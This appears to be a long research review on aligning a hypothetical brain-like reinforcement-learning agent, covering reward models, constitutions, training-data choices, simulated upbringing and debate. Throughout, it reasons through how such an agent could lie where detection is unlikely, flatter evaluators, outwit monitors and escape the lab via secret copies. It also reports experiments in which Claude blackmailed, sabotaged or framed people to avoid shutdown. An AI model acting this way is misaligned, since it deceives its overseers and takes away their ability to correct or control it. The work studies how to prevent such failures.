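Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores and reward models that score clips or reports are behaviorist. A reward for curiosity is not, because it depends on what the agent already knows. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that a powerful agent trained on behaviorist rewards will end up pretending to cooperate while it looks for chances to escape control. It condenses *Self-dialogue* (2025), in which Byrnes wrote both sides of a debate between an optimist and a pessimist and settled on an argument that neither had started with.

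The reward can penalize only misconduct that somebody detects. Suppose the solar-cell agent gets 1 point for a false report that succeeds, loses 10 if the staff catch it, and gets nothing for honestly reporting failure. If the staff catch a lie with probability p, lying yields 1 − 11p points on average. An agent that could not tell risky lies from safe ones would stop lying once the staff caught more than one in eleven. But an agent with a good model of the staff learns to value a lie with a 50% risk of detection at −4.5 and one with a 1% risk at +0.89. Raising the penalty to 100 makes the average reward for the second lie slightly negative, but a lie with a 0.5% risk still yields about +0.5 on average.

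Byrnes doubts that the agent would settle on the simpler rule of never lying, because today's agents already learn rules with exceptions. For example, a value function like MuZero's can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

The staff could also set traps, such as an apparently unguarded way to falsify a record, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but thinks they would mostly teach the agent to recognize traps. The agent might still want to falsify records and do so when it found a real opportunity, just as a prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot removes the guards and opens the door.

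The prisoner is a weaker example than the scone because he wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas the question is whether the agent acquires such a wish at all. Byrnes answers that small violations will have escaped notice and earned reward from the beginning, and that the agent's liking for them will spread to larger ones. He compares the agent to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and decides that he would like to go to outer space.

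Escaping would help the solar-cell agent with almost any goal. A secret copy outside the laboratory could buy computing power, run its own experiments, or break back in and change the records. Byrnes concedes that this doesn't prove the agent would try to escape, since learning algorithms often fail to find strategies that would earn more reward.

### Can better judges close the gap?

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the reward model, and the 2017 experiment supports it. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so the reward model had little basis for scoring better play. The team concluded that feedback has to continue throughout learning. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the reward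 as the agent acts and letting the agent request feedback on outcomes it is uncertain about, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

Paul Christiano has since said that he is most optimistic about reward functions that become smarter as the agent does. Byrnes grants that capable AI assistants might stop an agent from sliding far into deception, but says that they would still miss some violations. A commenter replied that the overseers need only be good enough that the agent cannot exploit them systematically. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumes the hostile AI has perfect abilities but every helpful AI has weaknesses.

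Byrnes answered that he was claiming only that the agent would like to escape if it were sure of success, not that it would ever be sure. On that reading, both could be right. A laboratory might receive honest reports for years from an agent that would rather cheat, as long as its monitoring stayed ahead of the agent's ability to evade it.

Retraining corrects only the errors that judges notice, so a second proposal is to use a much larger judge. This could be a pretrained language model, which, unlike a hand-written reward function, has already learned what fraud is. It could read every report, follow written principles, or help human judges find mistakes. Gao's results are encouraging, since larger reward models did better and the larger language model did not exploit their errors more than the smaller one did. But the systems tested were writing answers, and none had spent years learning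 about its judge. A larger network trained on the evaluators' choices would also have learned that the fake grasp was a good one. To do better, it would have needed to detect that depth information was missing or request another camera view.

Developers could instead train the judge on synthetic examples of good and bad conduct. This has an advantage over human comparisons because the writer of an example knows what happened in it, and can label a lie as bad even if it fooled everyone in the story. Byrnes expects a strong agent to find unusual cases that the resulting classifier scores wrongly, just as it could find ways to fool a person. Even a classifier with no such errors depends on the evidence it is given. It can recognize a description of fraud perfectly and still give a false report a high score if the camera footage and logs match the report.

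Another commenter proposes making the reward model cautious by having it estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its average score. A strange new process with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 would then score −2, below a familiar process with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which would score 2. If a small, safe trial cut the uncertainty about the new process to 0.5, its score would rise to 5.5. This answers one of Byrnes's complaints, that a fixed penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would also block good new ideas. It helps less with the fake grasp, because the reward model can be both wrong and confident if all the evaluators make the same mistake.

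Another objection is that training rewards actions over a limited period, so an escape that brings benefits only after that period should earn no reward. This seems fair for short language-model tasks. Byrnes replies that people can plan further ahead than the periods over which they were rewarded in the past, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The solar-cell agent's planner could likewise combine familiar steps into projects longer than any it had completed.

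### A reward model as the only drive

Suppose the laboratory gives the agent a reward model as its only drive and runs it for three years. At first the staff compare clips of flailing robot arms, and the 2017 results suggest this could go well. Later the agent's projects last for months, and the staff can't tell from a clip whether the agent carried one out honestly.

The number of comparisons would also become a problem. The contractors in 2017 took about four seconds per comparison, and at that pace one person could make roughly 5 million in three working years. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, 5 million comparisons support only about 11% more gain than 300,000. They permit a divergence of about 15.5, roughly what a developer would get by choosing the best of 15 million attempts. That might yield an excellent answer from a pretrained language model, but even the best of 15 million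 random sequences of motor commands would not produce a solar cell.

That calculation cannot be a strict limit on agents. By the same formula, the 900 comparisons for the backflip would only be enough to pick the best of about 2,400 random attempts, but the robot learned to do backflips reliably. Its reward model could generalize from one clip to similar ones, and the evaluators kept judging its latest behaviour. The solar-cell agent would rely on both for far longer, and also on judges who could still follow its work.

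A brain-like AGI would also influence the people comparing its outputs. Over three years it would learn which explanations please the staff and who checks the figures least carefully. If a reassuring report wins more comparisons than an accurate one, retraining adds that preference to the reward model, and the value function then learns it too. A language model in training can also flatter its evaluators, but it doesn't usually work beside the same people for years or choose which experiments they see.

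The zero point of the scale also begins to matter if somebody can switch the agent off. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged. But if being off always scores zero, adding 10 could raise ordinary moments above zero, and the agent would then gain by staying on, whatever it is doing. The designers would have to choose the zero point themselves, since comparisons don't determine it.

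Byrnes would prefer a reward function written in readable code that also takes into account what the agent is thinking. He suspects that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of such code, but nobody knows what those lines are. A laboratory could, however, start training a reward model now. For a while, the agent would probably behave better with a reward model than if it earned one point for every record-breaking cell, because the staff could give low ratings to a brighter lamp or a false report whenever they spotted one.

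## Constitutions and written principles

The laboratory could also write down what it wants. Developers of language models now write long documents, often called constitutions or specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and use them at several points in training. The laboratory's document might include the line "Report every failed batch, even if nobody asks." Its staff would write a few pages instead of judging millions of clips, and anyone could read the standard and dispute it.

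### Constitutional training in 2022

The method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label harmful answers. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour.

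"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives an example in which a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app. The researchers asked the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against getting into the wifi. They put each prompt through four rounds of criticism and revision, drawing a principle for each round at random from a list of 16. Then they trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

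The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first. Evidently, they had already learned what a harmless answer looks like before they were given any principles.

Reinforcement learning came next. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another language model compared them, given the conversation and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The probability it assigned to each answer became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

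When the judge model reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and a chatbot trained on its labels gave extreme answers. The team therefore limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 99% preference requires a score difference of 4.6 under the formula that reward models use for comparisons, whereas a 60% preference requires only 0.4.

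Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older chatbot had learned from human labels that probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the new chatbot began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to hostile prompts. The team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

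### Teaching the text and the reasons behind it

The 2022 chatbot was trained on answers and scores that the principles had helped to produce, but not on the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the text of such principles directly to models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI first trained a model without any safety data. It then added the relevant part of its safety policy to the model's prompts, collected reasoning that referred to the policy, and used a reward model to filter out poor examples. It deleted the policy from the prompts before training on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn to recall the policy unaided. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy.

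In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing the payment. The model decodes the message, notes in its reasoning that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI found that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

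More recent documents explain their reasons at greater length. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a text that explains the company's intentions as well as stating them. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and ideally to agree with the reasoning, though a few absolute prohibitions remain. The current version, *Claude’s Constitution*, is written primarily for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

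OpenAI similarly reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026 around five values: following people's intentions, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new ways to train models to learn these values and follow the document's principles, and that it acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect them. When OpenAI graded its later GPT-5 models against the Spec, they scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

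Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees less change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he argues that the five values are still rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution describes a character. He also finds many of the new examples too easy to teach a model what to do in a hard case. One rule he quotes requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation. This rule would apply to incidents like Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity exercises. Mowshowitz thinks it should cover all effects, not only side effects.

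In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a model behaves better when its training examples include ethical reasons. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples using extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to explain its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

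In another set of examples, much less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant itself resisted temptation and gave its reasons. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

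These results favour training on examples of good conduct that include reasons over training on examples of good conduct alone. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare reasons with a bare list of rules, so the experiment can't show whether Anthropic's explanatory style works better than a more rule-like one. Every version also trained the model to imitate text.

### Text to imitate

Developers use a written principle in three ways. They turn it into text for the model to imitate, give it to a judge as a scoring standard, and teach the model to recall it and reason about it before acting. Deliberative alignment combines all three, but a brain-like agent would not respond to each in the same way.

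Imitation seems to explain much of what Kutasov and colleagues found. They think a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

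The solar-cell agent would learn from such stories what people hope an AI will be like, but it would have no tendency to continue them in character. Its owners could add an imitation stage that trains the planner to propose whatever a conscientious technician would do next. This might help a lot in the first months, when the agent would otherwise be moving its robot arms at random. But the value function would still choose among the proposals, and it learns from reward. If careful work earned less reward than careless work, the agent would gradually stop choosing careful plans, even if its planner had learned to propose many of them.

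A commenter who has debated these questions with Byrnes assigns imitation a smaller role than Byrnes does, even in language models. On this view, pretraining supplies only potential behaviour, and reinforcement learning produces most of the alignment by selecting from it. If so, losing imitation would matter less than Byrnes expects, because alignment would depend more on the judge, which is easier to transfer.

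### A standard for the judge

The laboratory could have a language model read the agent's reports, instrument logs and camera footage every evening, score them against the written principles, and use the score as the agent's reward. Unlike a hand-written reward function, a language model already has a concept of fraud. Bai and colleagues tested language models on this sort of judging with 438 pairs of answers. Large models that reasoned before choosing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

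The agent still receives only a number. Byrnes stresses that a reward function is code and shapes the agent's desires as written, whatever its programmers meant. Here the code includes the judge's billions of weights and the programs that select its evidence. The staff may have written "report honestly", but the agent's learned desires depend on which reports this judge scores highly based on the footage it is given.

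Explaining the principles to the judge could improve those scores. The rule about failed batches doesn't mention batches that the agent abandons halfway, but a judge told that the rule exists to stop people repeating mistakes would probably count them as failed. The agent would then get a more sensible reward, although the explanation would have no direct effect on its desires. Kutasov and colleagues, writing about Claude, do not think that teaching a model the reasons for its principles would stop it from learning to cheat if training rewards cheating. They want developers to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

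The staff could also correct the standard by editing a sentence, whereas correcting a reward model trained on human choices would require new comparisons. The edit would change the next evening's score, but the agent would keep the desires it formed under the old wording until enough new rewards had altered them.

Bai and colleagues thought that AI supervision might scale if the supervisor's abilities grew in proportion to those of the system it supervised, and if the supervisor stayed aligned. The laboratory would have to keep replacing its judge for the judge's abilities to keep up with the agent's. After three years the agent would be using processes it had invented, and it would have had about a thousand evenings to learn which descriptions of them score well.

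The same commenter replied to Byrnes that language-model developers already face much the same questions. They compute rewards from a constitution or specification, as interpreted by another model, and have to work out how those rewards will affect their system's behavior. A brain-like reward function might be simpler to write, but its effects would depend on a complicated environment and on a value function that learns a great deal. The commenter complains that researchers mostly study the few reward schemes in use instead of trying different ones and comparing the results.

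Researchers could run such comparisons today by holding the training tasks fixed, changing the principles or the judge, and seeing which version produces a model that stays honest when it doesn't expect to be checked. A good result would be weaker evidence about the solar-cell agent because, as the commenter accepts, pretraining dramatically changes what reinforcement learning does, and the agent has had no pretraining.

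### A rule the agent understands and doesn't care about

Deliberative alignment works because the model treats a recalled policy as a reason to refuse. OpenAI taught the model to do this through imitation, then strengthened the behavior with reward. Anthropic also relies on what Claude has learned from human text. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in the constitution partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

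Even in a language model, understanding a rule does not guarantee obedience. Kutasov and colleagues quote typical reasoning from a model that chooses blackmail. The model describes the plan as an "ethical gray area" and acknowledges that it could count as blackmail, but goes ahead because being switched off would end its work. A model trained on the advice examples rejects the same plan as a betrayal of basic principles.

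For the solar-cell agent, take the rule about reporting every failed batch. By its second year, the agent can explain the rule to a new technician, decide correctly whether an abandoned batch counts, and suggest clearer wording. Then batch 212 fails. A string of failures usually costs the agent half its furnace time, so it considers leaving the batch out of the report. Byrnes's toy formula for desire, *w · x*, gives the value of that thought once the patterns have some invented numbers:

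| Pattern active in the thought | Activity, *x* | Weight, *w* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping all the furnace time | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| Breaking the reporting rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The staff finding out | 0.02 | −20 | −0.4 |

The agent leaves the batch out because that is worth 2.6, while reporting it would keep half the furnace time and is worth 1.5. Its world model has made no mistake, since the pattern for breaking the rule is fully active. But the pattern has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the option's value, and rereading the constitution wouldn't help. With a weight of −2, the omission would be worth only 0.6 and the agent would report the batch, but it would need the right rewards to learn that weight. Some people come to dislike breaking a rule because someone they admire keeps it, but that takes a social drive, which this agent doesn't have.

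A reason could change the agent's decision if it appealed to something the agent already wanted. For example, the constitution might explain that the night shift tends to repeat unreported failures, which can waste a week of furnace time. The thought of leaving out batch 212 would then also activate a pattern for losing that week, with an activity of 0.5 and a weight of −3. This would lower the value of the omission to 1.1, below that of an honest report, so the agent would report the failure. It would stop reporting such failures once it found another way to prevent the repeats, such as quietly changing the night shift's furnace settings. Explaining that the staff deserve the truth would not have changed the decision unless the agent already cared about the staff.

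## Choosing the training data

Explaining the rules had little effect on the solar-cell agent because the explanations appealed to desires it didn't have. The laboratory might try to instill those desires earlier, by choosing what the agent reads and sees while it is young. Developers of language models already leave some text out of the training data so that the model will lack dangerous knowledge, and they change how the text portrays AI in the hope of improving the model's character.

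### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

When a company publishes a model's weights, it can't stop anyone from retraining the model, and a few hundred steps of retraining usually undo its safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material, using biology that might help someone make a weapon as their test case. They measured the models' knowledge of it with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts.

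A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In one version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The stricter version discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining text. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing.

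The filtered models did poorly on the unwanted topics and as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use a dangerous fact if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. All of the defences failed when an attacker combined retraining with search.

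Choosing the training data doesn't depend on imitation, so this technique should carry over to some extent. If the laboratory left virology out of the solar-cell agent's library, the agent probably wouldn't learn it during three years of work on solar cells. Much of virology consists of experimental results that nobody can work out by thinking alone, and the laboratory has no viruses or animals with which to repeat the experiments.

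The laboratory would also like to keep the agent ignorant of facts about its own situation, such as how the test bench calculates scores, when the auditors come, and how the agent's computer connects to the rest of the building. This is much harder, because the agent uses the test bench every day and its curiosity drive rewards it for investigating whatever it can't yet predict. It could discover the trick with the brighter lamp from its own measurements. Withholding such facts might give the staff some extra months to improve their checks, but they should expect the agent to learn the facts eventually.

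Whatever the agent learns stays in its world model, and it might learn quickly. In *Two paths forward* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes uses 1,000 times the speed of human thought as an illustration, though he says the real figure could be much lower or higher. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 1.7 years to read 300 million tokens. An agent reading 1,000 times faster would need about 15 hours.

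### Changing how the text portrays AI

A language model's training data contains a lot of text about AI, including novels in which computers turn on their makers and research papers on how an AI might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes models behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic stories, news articles and papers in which an AI faces a tempting choice. These made up about 1% of the training data.

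The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered some of these scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | New scenarios |
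|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added examples of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Added examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the good examples show the AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has no example to follow. The advantage persisted after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. The examples also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of training. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

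Harmless further training usually weakens a model's alignment, but according to a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, it sometimes helped the models in that paper. The training moved them back toward their rates of misalignment before post-training, so models whose training data described AI only positively became more aligned.

Tice and colleagues did not train their models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the step that matters most for the comparison with a brain-like agent. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues did so in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good examples, a second copy on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

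On the original scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on text about AI did at least as well as the third, but whether the text described good AIs or bad ones made no consistent difference. The exception was a blackmail test where the good examples helped, which fits the drop in blackmail that Anthropic achieved with stories about admirable AIs. When the copies worked as agents on tasks that included programming problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

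OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the examples' effect might last longer if they came earlier. But Geodesic Research, the group behind the original experiment, has also lowered its expectations. It now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and suspects that long reinforcement learning causes many alignment failures. It is looking for ways to prepare models just before that stage. In one experiment, which Young describes, the group trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a specially marked mode, to try to confine misalignment to that mode.

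The good examples would do little for the solar-cell agent, which doesn't turn what it reads into behaviour. They might also do harm, because a story in which an AI thinks of a way to deceive its overseers and decides against it still describes the method. Tice and colleagues would leave out some material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning. For the solar-cell agent, the same precaution would mean leaving out many of the stories too.

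### Where the agent grows up

The agent's early experience is the closest thing in its life to pretraining. Unlike reading about good conduct, this experience comes with reward and so changes what the agent wants. The laboratory could raise the agent in a simulated laboratory where honest reports are always rewarded, then move it to the real one. Byrnes's starting point, however, is that designers should "mostly forget about the childhood environment", because the agent will go on learning in the real world, which they can't choose, until its habits suit the rewards there. He compares this with children who behave as their parents wish while they live at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

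In a simple model, early lessons fade only if the agent keeps acting in ways that correct them. Suppose one copy of the agent grew up among helpful simulated technicians and values asking for help at 4, while another grew up among rude ones and values it at −1. In the real laboratory, asking is worth 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each request removes a tenth of the remaining gap between a copy's value and 3, so about 10% of the original gap is left after 22 requests and 1% after 44. If both copies keep asking, they end up valuing help almost equally. But if working alone is worth 2, the second copy prefers that to asking, so it never learns that the real technicians are helpful and its value for asking stays at −1.

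### Twins, adoption and parenting

Byrnes's evidence that childhood fades comes from research on families. His *Heritability* (2025) reviews twin studies, which rely on the fact that identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half. In the simplest model, A is the share of the variation between people that comes from genes, C is the share that comes from the home in which siblings grow up together, and E is everything else. The correlations between twins are then

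r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

For example, correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 give A = 0.5 and C = 0. Studies of adults in rich countries typically find that about half the variation comes from genes and almost none from the shared home. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* adds that identical twins raised apart resemble each other about as much as those raised together.

If genes act in combination, the simple model's formula can give a value of C that is too low, or even negative. Byrnes therefore puts more weight on adoption studies, which avoid this problem and also tend to find little effect of the shared home. The Creativity Post's *How to Find a Parenting Effect* points out that if the same home affects children differently depending on their genes, a twin study counts the effect as genetic. Byrnes cites an adoption study of schooling that found no such interaction.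 Still, the objection matters for AI, because designers would choose the reward function and the childhood together, looking for this kind of combined effect.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes explains the findings with reinforcement learning. As people change jobs, cities and friends, they try out many ways of living and settle on those that suit their innate drives. That would explain why parenting can affect a child's behaviour but have little effect on the adult's, and why Americans could change their minds about gay marriage so quickly. A commenter objects that the range of possible lives is so large that someone might need more than a lifetime to get from one part of it to another, even without obstacles.

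Byrnes adds that parents don't control their children's rewards even during childhood. By his rough count, a child might enjoy defiant thoughts 3,000 times a day but hear praise only a few times, and may not like the praise. The laboratory has an advantage over parents because it writes the reward function. Staff who only praised the agent would be in the same position as parents, or a worse one, because most children have some drive to be liked and the agent might not.

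### When childhood lasts

Twin and adoption studies mostly compare ordinary homes, so they can't rule out large effects from extraordinary ones. Byrnes points to children who grew up in extreme neglect, and expects an AGI's childhood to be far outside the human range. Even among ordinary homes, childhood surroundings have lasting effects on religion, political party and accent. Parents can also introduce children to possibilities they would never have found on their own. Someone raised in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, is much more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult.

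Dishonesty is different because everyone discovers that they can be dishonest. Byrnes thinks that by adulthood, people have tried dishonesty and kept it up or stopped depending on how well it suited them. If he is right, a simulated childhood might leave the solar-cell agent with an unusual way of checking its measurements, but do little to keep it honest if false reports benefited it in the real laboratory.

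However, early desires can matter even if they would normally fade. An AGI might do something irreversible before they do, and Byrnes notes that it could modify itself more easily than a person can. An agent that left its simulation with a strong liking for accurate records could edit its own code to preserve that liking, and it could preserve a bad desire the same way. For these reasons, Byrnes qualifies his rule and considers childhood well worth studying as a way to influence an AGI.

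### Raising agents in simulated worlds

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that nobody could write all of an adult's knowledge into a machine by hand. They expect AGI to begin as the "child AI" that Alan Turing suggested, which knows little and learns from its surroundings. If the agent has to learn this way anyway, its designers have good reason to start it somewhere safe, such as a simulation. There it could send out a secret copy of itself, lose reward for it, and learn to dislike the idea without harming anyone.

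The agent might instead learn that secret copies reduce its reward only in places with simplified physics. Designers would need a simulation realistic enough that the agent didn't learn separate rules for the simulation and the real world. After early training in simulations, the agent might also make the opposite mistake and treat the real laboratory as another simulation, as Claude models did with real computer systems during their cybersecurity exercises.

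Raising an AGI among kind people would not be enough either. Byrnes notes that people sometimes raise wolves or chimpanzees with great affection and get mauled. Children have drives that make them respond to love, and designers would have to build those drives into an AGI. Byrnes is more sympathetic to a 2017 proposal by Jilk and colleagues to build in human social instincts and then raise the AGI in a loving family. He thinks this would probably work but be slow. At 1,000 times human speed, an AGI could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation with people would still take 30 weeks. He suggests letting the AGI watch videos at high speed, perhaps with labels marking which people to admire.

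Researchers could test how long the effects of an upbringing last with existing reinforcement learners such as Dreamer. They could give all the agents the same reward function, raise half of them in a world where others repay help and half where others exploit it, and then move them all to a third world. If Byrnes is right, the two groups should become alike wherever agents can easily try everything, but stay different where an early disappointment stops an agent from trying something again or where one act permanently removes an option. A second version could add a simple social drive to see whether upbringing then has a more lasting effect.

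OpenAI's experiment already used roughly this design, though with language models, which received different early training and then the same rewards. The results mostly support Byrnes, since the differences largely disappeared outside the original scenarios. But models that behave alike can still differ internally, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found. For some models, 40% of the samples were misaligned throughout pretraining, while for others the share rose from 5% to 80%. After the same corrective training, both groups' freely written answers were about equally aligned, but the correction had changed internal representations more selectively in the second group. A test on Dreamer agents should therefore compare their value functions as well as their behaviour.

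## Debate and iterated amplification

Later rewards will keep shaping what the solar-cell agent wants, whatever childhood the laboratory gives it. Those rewards are only as good as the staff's judgement of its work, and by the third year the staff may no longer understand that work. Scalable oversight methods let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AIs. In debate, a second AI looks for faults in what the first one says. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with a team of AI helpers, and a new model learns to imitate the team.

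### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs on a game in which two copies of a system each answer the same question. The copies then take turns making short statements, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

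The honest debater should win this game if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and say that only experiments can show where it holds. A person who scores finished answers can train an AI only on questions whose answers people can check. In theory, with perfect debaters, the same person could judge any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous number of steps.

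Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to her wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points out a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up in each round, and then whether that one number is prime.

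In the paper's experiment, a small neural network judged debates about pictures of handwritten digits. The judge had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels, and with six pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. Both debaters saw the whole picture. One named the true digit, the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge chose between them. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% on random pixels to 85.2% in debate.

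The honest debater's success depended heavily on the liar having to commit to one false digit in advance. Without this commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters also could not fake pixels. Irving and colleagues think debate needs evidence that can't be faked, since debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

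### A person with a growing team

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to AI helpers, and combines their replies. Developers then train a new model to go straight from the question to the combined answer, and copies of that model become the helpers for the next round.

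If the person has ten helpers, each of which can at first do what one person does alone, the first round's answers contain the work of 11 people. If each new model imitates the previous round's answers perfectly, the second round's answers contain the work of 111 people and the third round's 1,111. Proponents hope the system stays aligned because a person directs every round and the model learns only to do what that person would have done with more help. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates both methods to factored cognition, the practice of splitting a task into pieces a person can manage.

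Recursive reward modelling still trains agents by reinforcement learning. Developers train simple agents with a reward model based on human judgements, use those agents to help people judge a more capable one, and repeat. For the solar-cell agent, one helper might summarize its laboratory notes while another compares its furnace records with the electricity bill. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out this approach, also raised the questions of whether truth has the advantage in a debate when the facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

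### Debates between language models

Experiments with language models have begun to answer both. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. They tested 507 people across several experiments and chose the questions so that about half of the judges would start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer didn't help. Groups that used weighted voting reached 65.3%.

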